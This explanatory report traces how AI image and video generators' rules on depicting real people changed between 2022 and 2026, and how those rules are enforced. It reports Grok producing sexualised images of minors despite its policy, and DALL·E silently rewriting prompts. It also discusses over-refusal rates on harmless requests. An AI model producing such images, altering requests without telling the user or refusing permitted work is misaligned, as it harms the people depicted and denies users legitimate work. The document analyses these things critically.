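# How AI image and video generators changed their rules on depicting real people, and whether competition loosened them

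## What kinds of rule can a generator have about real people?

An image generator is a program that turns a written request, or prompt, into a new picture. A video generator does the same for video, often with sound. The companies that offer them (vendors, for short) include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and built the DALL·E and Sora generators; Google, with Gemini; Midjourney; and xAI, with its chatbot Grok. The programs learn from enormous collections of captioned images, including many photographs of actors, politicians and athletes, so they can often produce a recognisable face on request. A recognisable depiction of a real person's face, body or voice is called a likeness. Every vendor has to decide which likenesses its users may make, of whom, and for what purposes.

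Vendors have repeatedly changed their rules on depicting real people since 2022. It is hard to judge whether competition drove those changes without terms for the different kinds of rule, because two vendors that both "allow public figures" may allow different things.

### Naming a person and uploading a photograph

A user can get a picture of a real person by asking for it in words without supplying a photograph (generation by name), or by giving the generator a photograph of the person to alter or reuse (upload editing).

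A generator can draw a person from a name only if its training images included enough pictures of that person, so people generated by name are mostly famous. When a user uploads a photograph to edit, the photograph supplies the face, so a neighbour or a former partner is as easy to depict as a film star.

Permitting names while restricting uploads makes sense because a senator has a public role that a satirist or teacher may want to illustrate, and a press office that can deny a fake, whereas a neighbour has neither. Under OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), users could not edit an image of any real individual without that person's explicit consent, but they could generate images of many public figures from a text prompt. Public figures who objected could fill in a form. OpenAI also restricted uploads showing a photorealistic person when it launched its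 Sora 2 video model, according to the *Sora 2 System Card*, which describes the model's risks and safeguards.

The opposite rule, blocking famous names but allowing uploads, also makes sense. Someone who uploads a face may well be uploading their own, and Google, in *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps*, suggests uploading a photo to see yourself with a different hairstyle. Google offers upload editing there as an ordinary feature, closed to users under 18, and tells users not to violate other people's privacy rights. A vendor that worries mainly about political fakes and angry celebrities could choose this rule, and OpenAI came close to it in its Sora app by March 2026. According to *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), OpenAI tried to block public figures who had not agreed to appear, but let users animate photographs of family and friends after attesting that those people consented.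 An attestation is only the user's word, and the person in the photograph may know nothing about it.

### Four kinds of rule

Under a blanket ban, the vendor refuses to depict anyone in a certain class, whatever the purpose. OpenAI applied one to public figures in DALL·E 3, its 2023 image generator. A ban spares the vendor from guessing at motives, and users can understand it. But it blocks a history teacher's request as well as a forger's, and the vendor still has to decide who belongs to the class, such as whether a local mayor or a man who went viral once is a public figure.

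Under an opt-in rule, the vendor refuses to depict a person unless that person has agreed. Sora's "characters" feature worked this way. People recorded their own appearance and voice and chose who could use them. They could withdraw permission at any time, and they could see and delete any video in which their character appeared, including other users' drafts. No other kind of rule gives the depicted person as much control. It is also the worst for satire and criticism, since few politicians will agree to be mocked.

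Under an opt-out rule, the vendor allows depictions of a person unless that person objects. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, defended this choice in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She wrote that OpenAI did not want to judge who is "important enough" for protection, so it let anyone its models could depict decide for themselves. The weakness of this rule is that people have to know that the generator can depict them, find the form and fill it in, and a form sent to one vendor doesn't apply to the others.

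A harm-based rule allows depiction except for listed uses, typically sexual, harassing or deceptive ones. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* prohibit offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities and public figures, but not all images of them. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, on xAI's website, prohibits undressing real people, deceptively impersonating them and depicting them pornographically. Jang argued for moving OpenAI in this direction because broad restrictions always feel safest, while the jokes, lessons and small pleasures they prevent go uncounted. That seems right, but a mistaken ban annoys a user, while a harm-based rule that fails can hurt someone who has never used the product. The vendor also has to infer the user's purpose from a line of text and a picture, which is difficult because the same picture can be a joke in one place and a fraud in another.

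Real policies mix these kinds. When OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o in March 2025, it let public figures opt out and banned listed harms, according to its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Under that clause, consent matters only where the picture could pass for real.

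Vendors also apply different rules to public figures and private people. Public figures are sometimes the only people a vendor blocks by name, and sometimes the only people it lets users generate. Private people appear mostly in rules about uploads.

Minors get the strictest treatment almost everywhere. In the GPT-4o release, OpenAI refused all edits to uploaded photographs of realistic-looking children and tried to block photorealistic images of public figures under 18. To enforce the ban on edits, it used software that guessed ages, tuned to label doubtful cases as children. In OpenAI's own test, the software correctly identified 97% of the children but only 78% of the adults, so some adults presumably could not edit photographs of themselves.

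The dead cannot consent or object, so a vendor has to decide who can do so for them. OpenAI faced this question in October 2025 after the family of Martin Luther King Jr. complained about Sora videos. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reported that the company cited "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but let estates ask it not to use a likeness. This is an opt-out rule, with the estate making the choice. Whether heirs also have a legal claim varies from place to place.

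### Where a rule takes effect

A rule has an effect only when some part of the product applies it, which can happen in several places. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes how OpenAI applies its rules.

Rules can start with the training data, before the model exists. OpenAI filters this data to reduce personal information and uses classifiers, programs that sort content into categories, to keep out some explicit material. Filtering can limit what a model is able to draw, but it is an imprecise way to control likenesses. OpenAI had removed the most explicit images from the training data of DALL·E 3, yet the early version could still draw public figures reliably, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). Filters can also skew the data. OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for DALL·E 3 partly because they had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women.

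A generator can also apply rules to the request. Before a prompt reaches the image model, a language model checks it against OpenAI's policies, and the product refuses the request if the check finds a violation. The product can also change a prompt instead of refusing it. In DALL·E 3, ChatGPT rewrote prompts to remove the names of public figures. When a user asked for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach, ChatGPT changed his name to "a political leader", and the user got a picture of someone else.

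Rules can also cover uploaded photographs. OpenAI checks all the text and images that go into its generator with a monitor, a separate model trained to reason about its content policies. It also analyses the photograph and the prompt together. This matters for likenesses because a harmless snapshot of a colleague and the harmless instruction "add handcuffs" may be defamatory in combination.

The same monitor examines the finished image before the user sees it. Checking the prompt alone is not enough, because a model may draw a real person the prompt didn't name, as early DALL·E 3 occasionally did. In OpenAI's tests for the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the prompt check and the image check each caught violations that the other missed.

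The remaining kinds of rule apply after a picture is made. Users who break the rules can lose access to OpenAI's services, and they can appeal. OpenAI also attaches provenance marks, which record that a picture came from an AI system. One is C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of origin stored with the file. Another is SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind embedded in the image itself. These marks don't prevent anyone from making a picture. They help against deception if someone looks for them, but they hardly help against humiliation, because a fake nude can humiliate the person it depicts even when viewers know it is fake.

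Other vendors divide the work in similar ways. Google Cloud, which serves developers, distinguishes between the model declining a request in a text reply and a filter blocking the request or the result. It has separate filter codes for celebrities, for children and for people or faces in general. Google also leaves part of the rule to its customers. Its software documentation describes a setting that allows "prominent people" unless the developer switches them off. *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* describes a similar control for Google's older Imagen models, which let customers allow people of all ages, only adults (including celebrities) or nobody. So the rule may differ between Google's own app and another company's app built on the same model.

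### One request under each rule

Suppose a user types a request for a realistic photograph of a named, living senator at a street protest, and uploads nothing.

| Rule for public figures | What the user gets | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket ban | No picture, or an anonymous politician | Nothing the user or the senator does |
| Opt-in | No picture | The senator's agreement |
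| Opt-out | The picture | The senator's objection |
| Harm-based | It depends on the list of harms | The scene, the realism, the apparent purpose |

Under a blanket ban, the prompt check should block the request as soon as it recognises the senator's name, and the image check is meant to catch any recognisable senator who appears anyway. Opt-in and opt-out rules need the same recognition, plus a list of who has opted in or out. The great majority of senators have never contacted the vendor, so users can depict them under an opt-out rule but not under an opt-in rule.

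The harm-based row is difficult because vendors list different harms. The senator marching peacefully is neither undressed nor in a pornographic scene, so under SpaceXSI's policy the only question is whether a fake photograph counts as deceptive impersonation. Midjourney's guidelines, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Midjourney Community Guidelines*, are broader. They protect everyone, "famous or otherwise", from pictures that "could be used" for harassment, defamation or other harm. Read literally, that covers almost any convincing picture of a politician at a protest. Under OpenAI's current clause, a realistic photograph of an event that never happened looks like a clear case of confusing authenticity unless the senator consents, but a cartoon of the same scene would not be. These are readings of the texts, and the products may behave otherwise.

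OpenAI's July 2025 guidance required the senator's explicit consent if a user uploaded a press photograph of her and asked the generator to place her at the protest. It did not require her consent if the user typed her name instead, even though the finished pictures might be almost identical.

### Written rules, enforced rules and what a model can do

A generator has a written rule, which the vendor publishes, and an enforced rule, which is what the product refuses in practice. The two can differ widely, and Grok is the plainest example. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* already prohibited the sexualisation of children and pornographic likenesses. Yet Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that Grok produced and posted images of minors in minimal clothing around the start of January 2026. Comparing vendors by their policy pages alone would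 have missed this gap.

How well a model can draw a person can also be mistaken for either kind of rule. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Sony AI, sorted every request into one of three outcomes: the product refuses, it returns an image without the recognisable subject, or it returns an image with it. Celebrities were among the subjects the generators refused least often, but they were also the ones the generators least often rendered recognisably. A tester who counted only recognisable faces would have concluded that the vendors were strict, when the models were often just bad at faces. Conversely, if a vendor releases a better model without changing any rule or filter, the model will produce more recognisable images of real people, and the vendor's policy will appear to have loosened.

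A relaxation is a rule change that lets users make more depictions of real people, and a tightening is one that lets them make fewer. The written rule and the enforced rule can each be relaxed or tightened separately. In mid-January 2026, xAI announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). These measures tightened the enforced rule, whether or not the written rule changed.

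Neither term means that a product has become more or less safe, so "erosion" is an ambiguous word for these changes. Jang foresaw that people might think OpenAI's March 2025 policy lowered safety standards, and she thought this would be unfair to the research and debate behind it. Even if the team was careful, the change was a relaxation, because users could make pictures of politicians that DALL·E 3 had refused. Jang herself called the new policies "more permissive". A single release can also loosen some rules and tighten others. The release Jang was defending began allowing users to generate adult public figures by name, but it allowed no edits to uploaded photographs of children.

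## What did vendors forbid between 2022 and 2024?

Between 2022 and 2024, some of the main rule changes tightened restrictions and others loosened them. OpenAI refused to depict public figures for almost the whole period, but it loosened its rule on photographs three months after tightening it. Two of its main rivals let users depict most famous people from the start.

| Date | Vendor and product | Change | Effect on depictions of real people |
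|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | OpenAI, DALL·E 2 | Block on names widened from leading politicians to all public figures; no uploads of realistic faces | Tightening |
| August 2022 | Stability AI, Stable Diffusion | Public release with no block on names | New product with a looser rule |
| September 2022 | OpenAI, DALL·E 2 | Face uploads permitted with consent | Relaxation |
| November 2022 | Stability AI, Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Celebrities harder to generate | Fewer depictions, without a rule against them |
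| December 2022 | Stability AI, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Milder filter on the training images | Partial reversal |
| March 2023 | Midjourney | "Arrested" blocked as a prompt word | Very narrow tightening |
| October 2023 | OpenAI, DALL·E 3 | Ban on public figures kept, with more checks behind it | Similar written rule, firmer enforcement |
| February 2024 | Google, Gemini | No images of people at all | Tightening |
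| August 2024 | Google, Gemini | Images of people return, without photorealistic public figures | Partial relaxation |

### DALL·E 2 bans faces, then lets some back in

OpenAI began previewing DALL·E 2 to a limited number of people in April 2022. It blocked requests for prominent politicians but not for other celebrities, and it didn't let users share photorealistic faces on social media. OpenAI changed both rules at once, in a notice that appears in the OpenAI forum thread *New DALL-E content sharing policy*. Users could now share realistic faces, but DALL·E would refuse any upload that contained one and any request for a public figure. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* places the change around 21 June. The change gave users more freedom with portraits of invented people but tightened the rules on real people, since users could no longer generate celebrities or upload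 photos of their own faces.

A forum user soon asked whether the ban covered dead public figures such as Napoleon and Elvis, and what would happen to the Mona Lisa. Someone replied in the same thread with a prediction that the debate would not matter in practice, because competitors would undercut the whole "responsible AI" movement.

OpenAI's content policy of 20 July 2022, reproduced in full in *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (Grimm, 2026), banned users from creating images of public figures, "including celebrities", and from uploading pictures of people without their consent. To prevent deepfakes, it also banned uploads of all realistic faces, "even when the face belongs to you". The policy forbade "mocking, threatening, or bullying an individual" and political content, including politicians, ballot boxes and protests. A cartoon mocking a president would therefore have broken the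 rules on public figures, politics and mockery.

Grimm's first request, in late July 2022, suggests how far this reached. He asked for a crucified pope as Francis Bacon might have painted it, combining two of the painter's best-known themes. OpenAI's product refused and warned him that further violations might lead to automatic suspension. It didn't tell him which rule he had broken, so the trigger could have been the pope, the crucifixion or something else. This is one user's experience, and Grimm is not a neutral source. Still, his complaint fits the text of the policy, which listed broad categories without giving reasons, so the safest course for users was to avoid anything close to them.

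The ban on face uploads lasted about three months. *Editing photos with faces on DALL·E is back* (Nono.MA, 2022) reproduces an email of 19 September 2022 in which OpenAI told users that they could upload and edit photographs with faces. OpenAI wrote that users missed trying outfits and hairstyles on themselves. It also mentioned a reconstructive surgeon who had used DALL·E to help patients picture their results, and filmmakers who wanted to edit scenes with people in them. It said it now had stronger filters against sexual, political and violent requests, and new ways to detect misuse.

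OpenAI relaxed its written policy by deleting the line about realistic faces, as Grimm notes. It kept the line about consent, which had mattered little while all realistic faces were banned. The written rule now allowed users to edit uploaded faces with consent, which had been banned entirely. In practice OpenAI relied heavily on users' word that they had consent, and PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) found it unclear how the company would enforce the rule. OpenAI still banned generating public figures by name, and its filters refused when Beebom tried some celebrities' names after the change.

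Competition might explain the September change, but the timing alone can't settle it. Four weeks earlier, the startup Stability AI had released a rival generator with hardly any restrictions. However, OpenAI mentioned users and filters in its email and did not mention rivals. It also kept its ban on celebrities, even though that was one of the plainest differences between the two products. PetaPixel thought OpenAI was positioning itself as the more respectable choice, which would also be a response to competition, but one that favors strict rules. Still, ordinary customers probably care more about editing family photos than about making pictures of film stars, so pressure from rivals could well have loosened the rules on editing photos first.

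### Stable Diffusion leaves the rule to the user

That rival was Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its files and run them without the maker's filters. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) noted just before the public release that the model lacked the filters that stopped DALL·E 2 from making images of public figures.

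The research group behind Stable Diffusion released it under a harm-based licence, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022). Users may not defame, disparage or harass others, spread verifiably false information in order to hurt someone, or exploit minors. Anyone who passes the model on must pass on the same restrictions. Nothing in the list forbids depicting a real person as such. The developers' documentation page on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, *Stable Diffusion v1-1*, describes impersonating people without their consent as a misuse, but the licence's list of forbidden uses does not mention consent.

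Vendors can't enforce their rules by refusing requests when people run a model on their own computers, because the requests never reach the vendor. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* told users that they were responsible for using the model ethically and legally. It said the model came with a safety classifier, on by default, whose settings users could readily adjust. By 20 September, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces* (2022), people had used a leaked copy of Stable Diffusion to make nude images of celebrities.

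Stability AI then made celebrities harder to generate. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, reported the change in version 2.0, which came out barely three months after the first. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, attributed this apparent tightening to a new text encoder, the part of a generator that turns the words of a prompt into numbers that steer the picture. Mostaque said the old encoder, which came from OpenAI, knew "loads of celebrities and artists", while the new one, from the dataset group LAION, did not. If he was right, some of Stable Diffusion's ability to depict famous people came from OpenAI, which did not allow such images in its own product.

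Meyer was not entirely convinced. He reported that Mostaque was less keen to discuss whether fear of lawsuits lay behind the change, and thought it reasonable to assume that it did. Both accounts could be true, since a company worried about lawsuits has little reason to regret losing such a feature by accident. Either way, users got fewer recognisable faces because the model had become worse at producing them, and Stability AI did not announce a rule against depicting celebrities.

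But Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data deliberately. Mostaque argued that an open model couldn't safely contain both children and pornography, because users could combine them. Users complained of censorship, and the filter also removed many ordinary pictures of people. On 7 December 2022, Stability AI said in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that it had listened to its users and made the filter less aggressive. The filter still removed adult content, but the new version of the model was better at people and "pop culture". Stability AI had in effect relaxed the restriction within weeks, and it attributed the change to its users' complaints.

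Grimm suspects that Stable Diffusion also put pressure on OpenAI. In November 2022 OpenAI gave up its claim to own the images that users made with DALL·E, and Grimm asks whether competition from a free rival was the reason, though he calls the idea "pure speculation". Even if he is right, a change to commercial terms under pressure doesn't show whether OpenAI would also change its rules on real people.

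### Midjourney and the fakes of March 2023

Midjourney took a position between OpenAI and Stability AI. It ran its generator as a service, mostly through the chat platform Discord, so it could refuse requests, but it refused few for famous people. The Decoder found in March 2023 that Midjourney's guidelines broadly banned images that were "inherently disrespectful, aggressive, or otherwise abusive", along with adult content and gore, but did not mention politics. In The Decoder's tests, Midjourney generated images of Donald Trump, Joe Biden, Vladimir Putin and Angela Merkel, and blocked only "Xi Jinping".

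David Holz, Midjourney's founder, had explained the exception for the Chinese president on Discord in 2022. BGR's *AI Image Generator Midjourney Ends Free Trials* quotes him as wanting "to minimize drama", and he thought keeping the tool available to people in China mattered more than other users' satire. This blanket ban protected one man to preserve access to a country, so commercial interest can tighten a rule as well as loosen it. The ban also shows how much depended on one person's judgment. Stanley-Becker and Harwell's *Trump, the Pope and Yoda* described a tiny company with a few advisers and engineers and "unchecked authority" over what its users could make.

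On 15 March 2023 Midjourney released version 5, which drew hands, light and faces much more convincingly. The following week, when New York prosecutors were thought to be close to charging Trump, Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative website Bellingcat, used Midjourney to depict the arrest. BuzzFeed News reported that he posted 50 images on Twitter and that they quickly went viral. The Associated Press article *That photo of Trump being tackled by police isn’t what you think* (Lajka and Marcelo, 2023) covered them as a sign of a new era of disinformation. Days later, an image appeared of Pope Francis in a fashionable white puffer coat. *What is Midjourney* (Hetzner, 2023) noted that it looked real to the untrained eye.

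The fake image of police officers tackling a former president could mislead people about a major political event. The fake image of the Pope in a coat was harmless, except that people believed it. A harm-based rule against political deception would prohibit the first image but allow the second, while a blanket ban on likenesses would prohibit both.

Midjourney responded by adding "arrested" to its list of banned prompt words, and Higgins said that it appeared to have banned him. Users could still generate images of Trump. The Decoder pointed out that blocking the word came too late for images that had already spread, that other wordings still worked, and that the word had many legitimate uses. One user said they had cancelled a $50-a-month subscription over the blocked word, an example of how stricter rules can cost a vendor money.

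Several outlets also reported that Midjourney had ended its free trials because of the fakes. Holz denied this, telling TechRadar (*Midjourney didn’t flinch at fake Trump images*) that people signing up for multiple free accounts were bringing down the service for paying customers. He had an interest in saying so, but Gizmodo's *Midjourney Shuts Down Free Trial Access Amid Deepfake Bonanza* supports his account. It reports that he indicated the latest political fakes came from version 5, which only paying customers could use. Ending free trials couldn't have stopped those fakes, so it doesn't count as a tightening of the rule on real people.

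Holz said he didn't know where to draw the line. "There's an argument to go full Disney or go full Wild West", he told a live audience on Discord, and he found everything in between painful. He promised new moderation systems. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later tested how well Midjourney enforced its rules. Its report, *AI image tool Midjourney is being used to generate conspiratorial and racist*, identified 100 racist or conspiratorial images that users had made despite the ban on disrespectful content and an automated moderator. Some showed George Floyd, whom a Minneapolis police officer murdered in 2020, committing invented crimes.

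None of this seems to have hurt Midjourney's business. Taipei Times (2024) put its revenue at US$200 million a year in January 2024, without marketing or venture capital, and noted that a new version could make even more realistic fakes. Midjourney's looser rules may have attracted some of its customers, but so may the quality of its pictures, and revenue figures don't show how much each contributed.

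### DALL·E 3 keeps the ban

OpenAI's next generator, DALL·E 3, came out in October 2023, half a year after the Trump and Pope images. Despite Midjourney's success, OpenAI kept its ban on public figures and added more ways to enforce it. OpenAI wrote that a recent rise in AI images of public figures had raised concerns about disinformation, consent and misrepresentation, but that it had seen no evidence of large-scale misuse of DALL·E 2 for disinformation over the previous year. The ban was therefore a precaution, and OpenAI's concern came at least partly from what people were doing with other vendors' products.

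In a trial of the early model with more than 100,000 requests, about 3,500 images contained public figures. OpenAI responded by extending its list of blocked names and adding refusals by ChatGPT and a classifier for finished images, in addition to rewriting prompts.

OpenAI then ran two tests. The first used 500 prompts, written by GPT-4, that asked for public figures. The early version had produced a public figure in 2.5% of images, and the launch version produced none. The second used 500 prompts from the trial that asked less openly but that OpenAI knew were likely to yield public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of these, and the image component refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% produced a public figure, and the rest, a little over a third, produced an image without one.

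These figures show that OpenAI enforced the rule firmly, though it ran the tests itself and on its own prompts. They also suggest that the rule blocked some harmless requests. OpenAI refused nearly two thirds of the requests in the second test and did not report how many of those users had wanted a real celebrity. Someone who asked for "a famous pop star" might have been happy with an invented one.

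### 2024: Google stops drawing people

In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely on X. The rules described above already forbade such images. OpenAI blocked nudity and celebrities, Midjourney banned adult content, and the Stable Diffusion licence prohibited harassment. Better enforcement of these rules would have helped more to prevent similar incidents than adding new ones, but no vendor could enforce its rules on a model running on a user's own computer.

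Google made the most sweeping change of the period a month later, when it paused Gemini's generation of all images of people, real or invented. It did this after complaints about the chatbot drawing historical figures with the wrong ethnicity, so the dispute was about accuracy and race rather than consent.

In August 2024, after a pause, Google let Gemini generate people again but prohibited photorealistic images of public figures. This was stricter than Midjourney's practice in 2023 and close to the policy of OpenAI, which kept its own ban until March 2025. Also in August 2024, xAI gave Grok its first image features, under much looser rules.

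## What did OpenAI change in March 2025, and what is its rule now?

OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT rejected 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, Joe Biden, Tim Walz and JD Vance in the month before the 2024 US presidential election, according to PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Rejected 250,000 Image Generation Requests of US Election Candidates* (2024). On 25 March 2025, OpenAI put a new image generator into ChatGPT and ended its blanket block on images of public figures.

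### What the new rule allowed

The new generator was part of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, whereas DALL·E had been a separate program. It could alter photographs, follow detailed instructions and make pictures that looked like photographs. OpenAI warned in its addendum to the GPT-4o system card that without safeguards these abilities could harm the people depicted.

In the addendum, OpenAI wrote that the model could often depict a public figure from a text prompt alone, and that at launch the company would not block this for adult public figures. Instead, it would apply the safeguards it already used when someone uploaded a realistic photograph of a person for editing, which aim to stop violent, hateful or erotic images and instructions for illegal activities. OpenAI would also try to block photorealistic images of public figures under 18, and any public figure could opt out. It hoped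 the change would help "educational, historical, satirical and political speech".

"The same safeguards" included the content filters, which OpenAI applied to both edited and generated pictures, but not consent, which it required from the depicted person only for edits.

In the same release, OpenAI refused requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, although users could ask for a portrait of a famous living painter. It called the refusal a conservative choice while it learned how artists used the tool.

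In *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) singled out the passage on public figures as much more permissive than the DALL·E policy. He also noticed that OpenAI was releasing the generator gradually. Some users' requests still went to DALL·E, and at first ChatGPT didn't show which generator had made a picture. DALL·E presumably kept its ban, so for a while one user could get a picture of a politician when another user was refused one of the same person.

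### Jang's case for the change

Joanne Jang of OpenAI defended the policy that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She wrote that OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm.

One of her reasons was that employees of an AI company should not decide what people may create, or who is important enough to protect. This is a good objection to a list of blocked names, which somebody at the company has to write. But it doesn't favour opt-out over opt-in, because a company that refuses to depict anyone without permission doesn't have to rank people either. OpenAI chose opt-in for its Sora video app six months later. Under the new policy, employees also still decided which pictures count as hateful or erotic, and they chose to block living artists' styles but not their faces.

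Jang cited requests to make a person in a picture look heavier as an example of everyday value that goes uncounted. The older model had refused these, which implied that being heavy was offensive. Nobody files a complaint about a joke they never got to make, but many people hurt by a picture don't complain either, because they never learn that it exists or where it came from. Making someone look heavier is a harmless joke when the photograph is of the user, but it may be bullying when it is of a classmate.

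The 250,000 refusals before the election show that many people wanted pictures of politicians. Testing Jang's claim would also require knowing how many of them were satirists and how many were forgers, which the total doesn't show.

Her remaining reason was progress on "more precise technical levers", and the addendum contains some evidence on this. OpenAI tested the full system on prompts from outside testers who were trying to break the rules. It avoided making a forbidden image 97.1% of the time but wrongly refused 14.4% of acceptable requests. For violent, abusive or hateful imagery, the group that includes bullying, the figures were 95.2% and about a fifth. On prompts meant to resemble real use, the system wrongly refused fewer than 1% of acceptable requests but made a forbidden image about 7% of the time.

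So the filters worked fairly well but still made many mistakes in both directions. More importantly, none of these results covers public figures. OpenAI had published how often its DALL·E 3 ban let a public figure through, but it published no comparable rate for the looser rule, such as how often the generator produced a deceptive picture of a politician. Precise controls are the most important reason for the change, but readers have to trust OpenAI that they work for likenesses.

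Jang's arguments about employees' judgment and everyday value would have been just as good in 2023, when OpenAI renewed its ban. Either the controls had improved by 2025, or something else had changed that she left out. She did not mention competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggested that other factors may have played a part, pointing to xAI's permissive Grok and political pressure over content moderation. Her silence is weak evidence either way, since a company explaining its principles would be unlikely to mention a rival even if competition had influenced its decision.

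Jang answered the charge that OpenAI had lowered its safety standards by defending the people who made the decision, but a careful team can still choose a policy that does more harm. Her more relevant argument came from her colleague Jason Kwon, who had told her that ships are safest in the harbour and that the safest model refuses everything. By this reasoning, OpenAI accepted some extra risk in return for a more useful product. That trade is defensible, but judging it requires knowing how much harm followed. OpenAI promised in the addendum to monitor how people used the ability and to adjust its policies if necessary, but its system cards for later generators do not include what it learned about public figures.

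### Who can opt out, and who would know to

The addendum and the July 2025 guidance offer the opt-out to public figures, but Jang wrote that it was for "anyone who can be depicted by our models". The difference matters to slightly famous people, such as a regional newsreader or a retired footballer, because the model may be able to draw them even though OpenAI might not count them as public figures. Neither the addendum nor the guidance defines "public figure".

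OpenAI mentioned the form in a technical addendum and on a guidance page written for users, and Jang mentioned the opt-out in her newsletter. A person who never uses ChatGPT has little reason to read any of these. People also can't easily tell whether they need the form, because the only sure way to learn whether the model can draw them is to ask it to.

As OpenAI described it, the opt-out seems to be all or nothing, with no option to allow cartoons but refuse fake photographs. Yet people often object to a particular picture or video. When BGR criticised how easily ChatGPT could now make deepfakes, it mentioned a video attacking Kanye West that the actor Scarlett Johansson had publicly objected to. A senator who enjoys being caricatured but fears forged photographs would have to allow both or refuse both.

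OpenAI published no number for how many people have used the opt-out form in the addendum or its later system cards, so the total is unknown. On release day, Willison wondered whether there would be a "stampede" of public figures opting out. Two weeks later, the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2025), gave its impression, without a count, that there was a flood of generated public figures and that politicians had either decided against opting out or didn't know they could.

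Firmer evidence comes from a small test in October 2025, when the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked ChatGPT for images of 15 politicians, technology leaders and other well-known people at a protest. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025), ChatGPT depicted about half of them, including Vance, Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York. If the opt-out worked, none of the people depicted had used it six months after the launch. The refusals are harder to interpret because the test used only one scene. Some of the others may have opted out, or a filter may have blocked images of them at a protest.

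The opt-out does almost nothing for private people, because the model usually can't draw them by name. Jang did not discuss them in her post, and a reader replied asking about opt-outs for "normal" figures. Private people have to rely on the consent rule for edits, but ChatGPT can't check whether they have consented.

Content filters help with the worst pictures, such as nudes, but they are much less useful against harassment that depends on private knowledge. OpenAI admitted in the addendum that users might harass someone "in ways that would only be apparent to the intended recipient". For example, a filter may allow a picture of a teenager standing on a certain bridge, even though she would recognize the picture as a threat.

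People in this position can complain afterwards. Chan Park, OpenAI's head of policy for the US and Canada, told US senators in a letter about non-consensual intimate images that the company had set up a public form for reporting violations when it launched Sora. Park also said OpenAI's policies prohibit using someone's likeness without permission. That is much stricter than the rule in the addendum, which treats public figures as having given permission unless they object.

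### From Images 1.5 to Images 2.5

OpenAI has released three more versions of the generator since March 2025, and each time it has written much less about famous people than it did then.

| Generator | Release | What OpenAI wrote about real people | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o image generation | March 2025 | Adult public figures allowed, with content filters | Yes |
| Images 1.5 | December 2025 | Edits keep people's appearance consistent | No mention |
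| Images 2.0 | April 2026 | Greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes | No mention |
| Images 2.5 | September 2026 | Same warning, plus test results for a mixed category that includes real people | No mention |

OpenAI's launch post for Images 1.5, *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025), contained nothing about rules on real people. OpenAI promised edits that changed only what the user asked for, and more believable clothing and hairstyle try-ons. These improvements may have mattered more to private people than a rule change would have, because a better photo editor makes a more convincing fake from the same photo.

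In the system card for Images 2.0, OpenAI warned that, without safeguards, the model's realism could allow more convincing deepfakes, including political and sexual imagery of real people. It said such images violated its policies. OpenAI tested the standard version with 3,112 attempts to produce forbidden images of all kinds. The model generated 685 such images, and the filters caught all but 27. OpenAI did not report how many of the 685 showed real people.

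The version with a "thinking mode" could also search the web while it worked. OpenAI did not say whether it can look up photographs as well as facts. If it can, being little known gives people less protection against others generating images of them by name.

OpenAI repeated the deepfake warning in the Images 2.5 card and broke its test results down by category. It put "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a catch-all category with religious figures, religious satire, attempts to get around the safeguards and requests based on images. The more precise of the two new models showed the tester a forbidden image in 1.64% of the attempts in this category, compared with 2.08% for Images 2.0. OpenAI did not find the difference statistically significant, and readers cannot tell from the combined figure how the model handles real people.

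Read literally, that category covers every generated picture of a real person, since all of them are fabricated, and stopping them all would bring back the DALL·E ban. In 2025 OpenAI named satire as a benefit of the looser rule, but here it mentions only religious satire, as something to guard against.

OpenAI may have tightened its rule without announcing it, but a more ordinary explanation is that system cards mostly cover risks, and the addendum was unusual in announcing a permission. OpenAI also wrote in both 2026 cards that it had moved from matching images against a list of categories to judging whether an image would do real harm. That sounds like an extension of Jang's approach, and it would be strange to combine it with a new blanket ban.

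Meanwhile, the models have become better at faces, and far more people may be using them. OpenAI reported in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) that ChatGPT and the version for developers were producing more than 3 billion new images a week, and that people and other subjects taken from reference photos now looked more recognisable. Even if only one image in a thousand showed a public figure, that would be more than 3 million a week.

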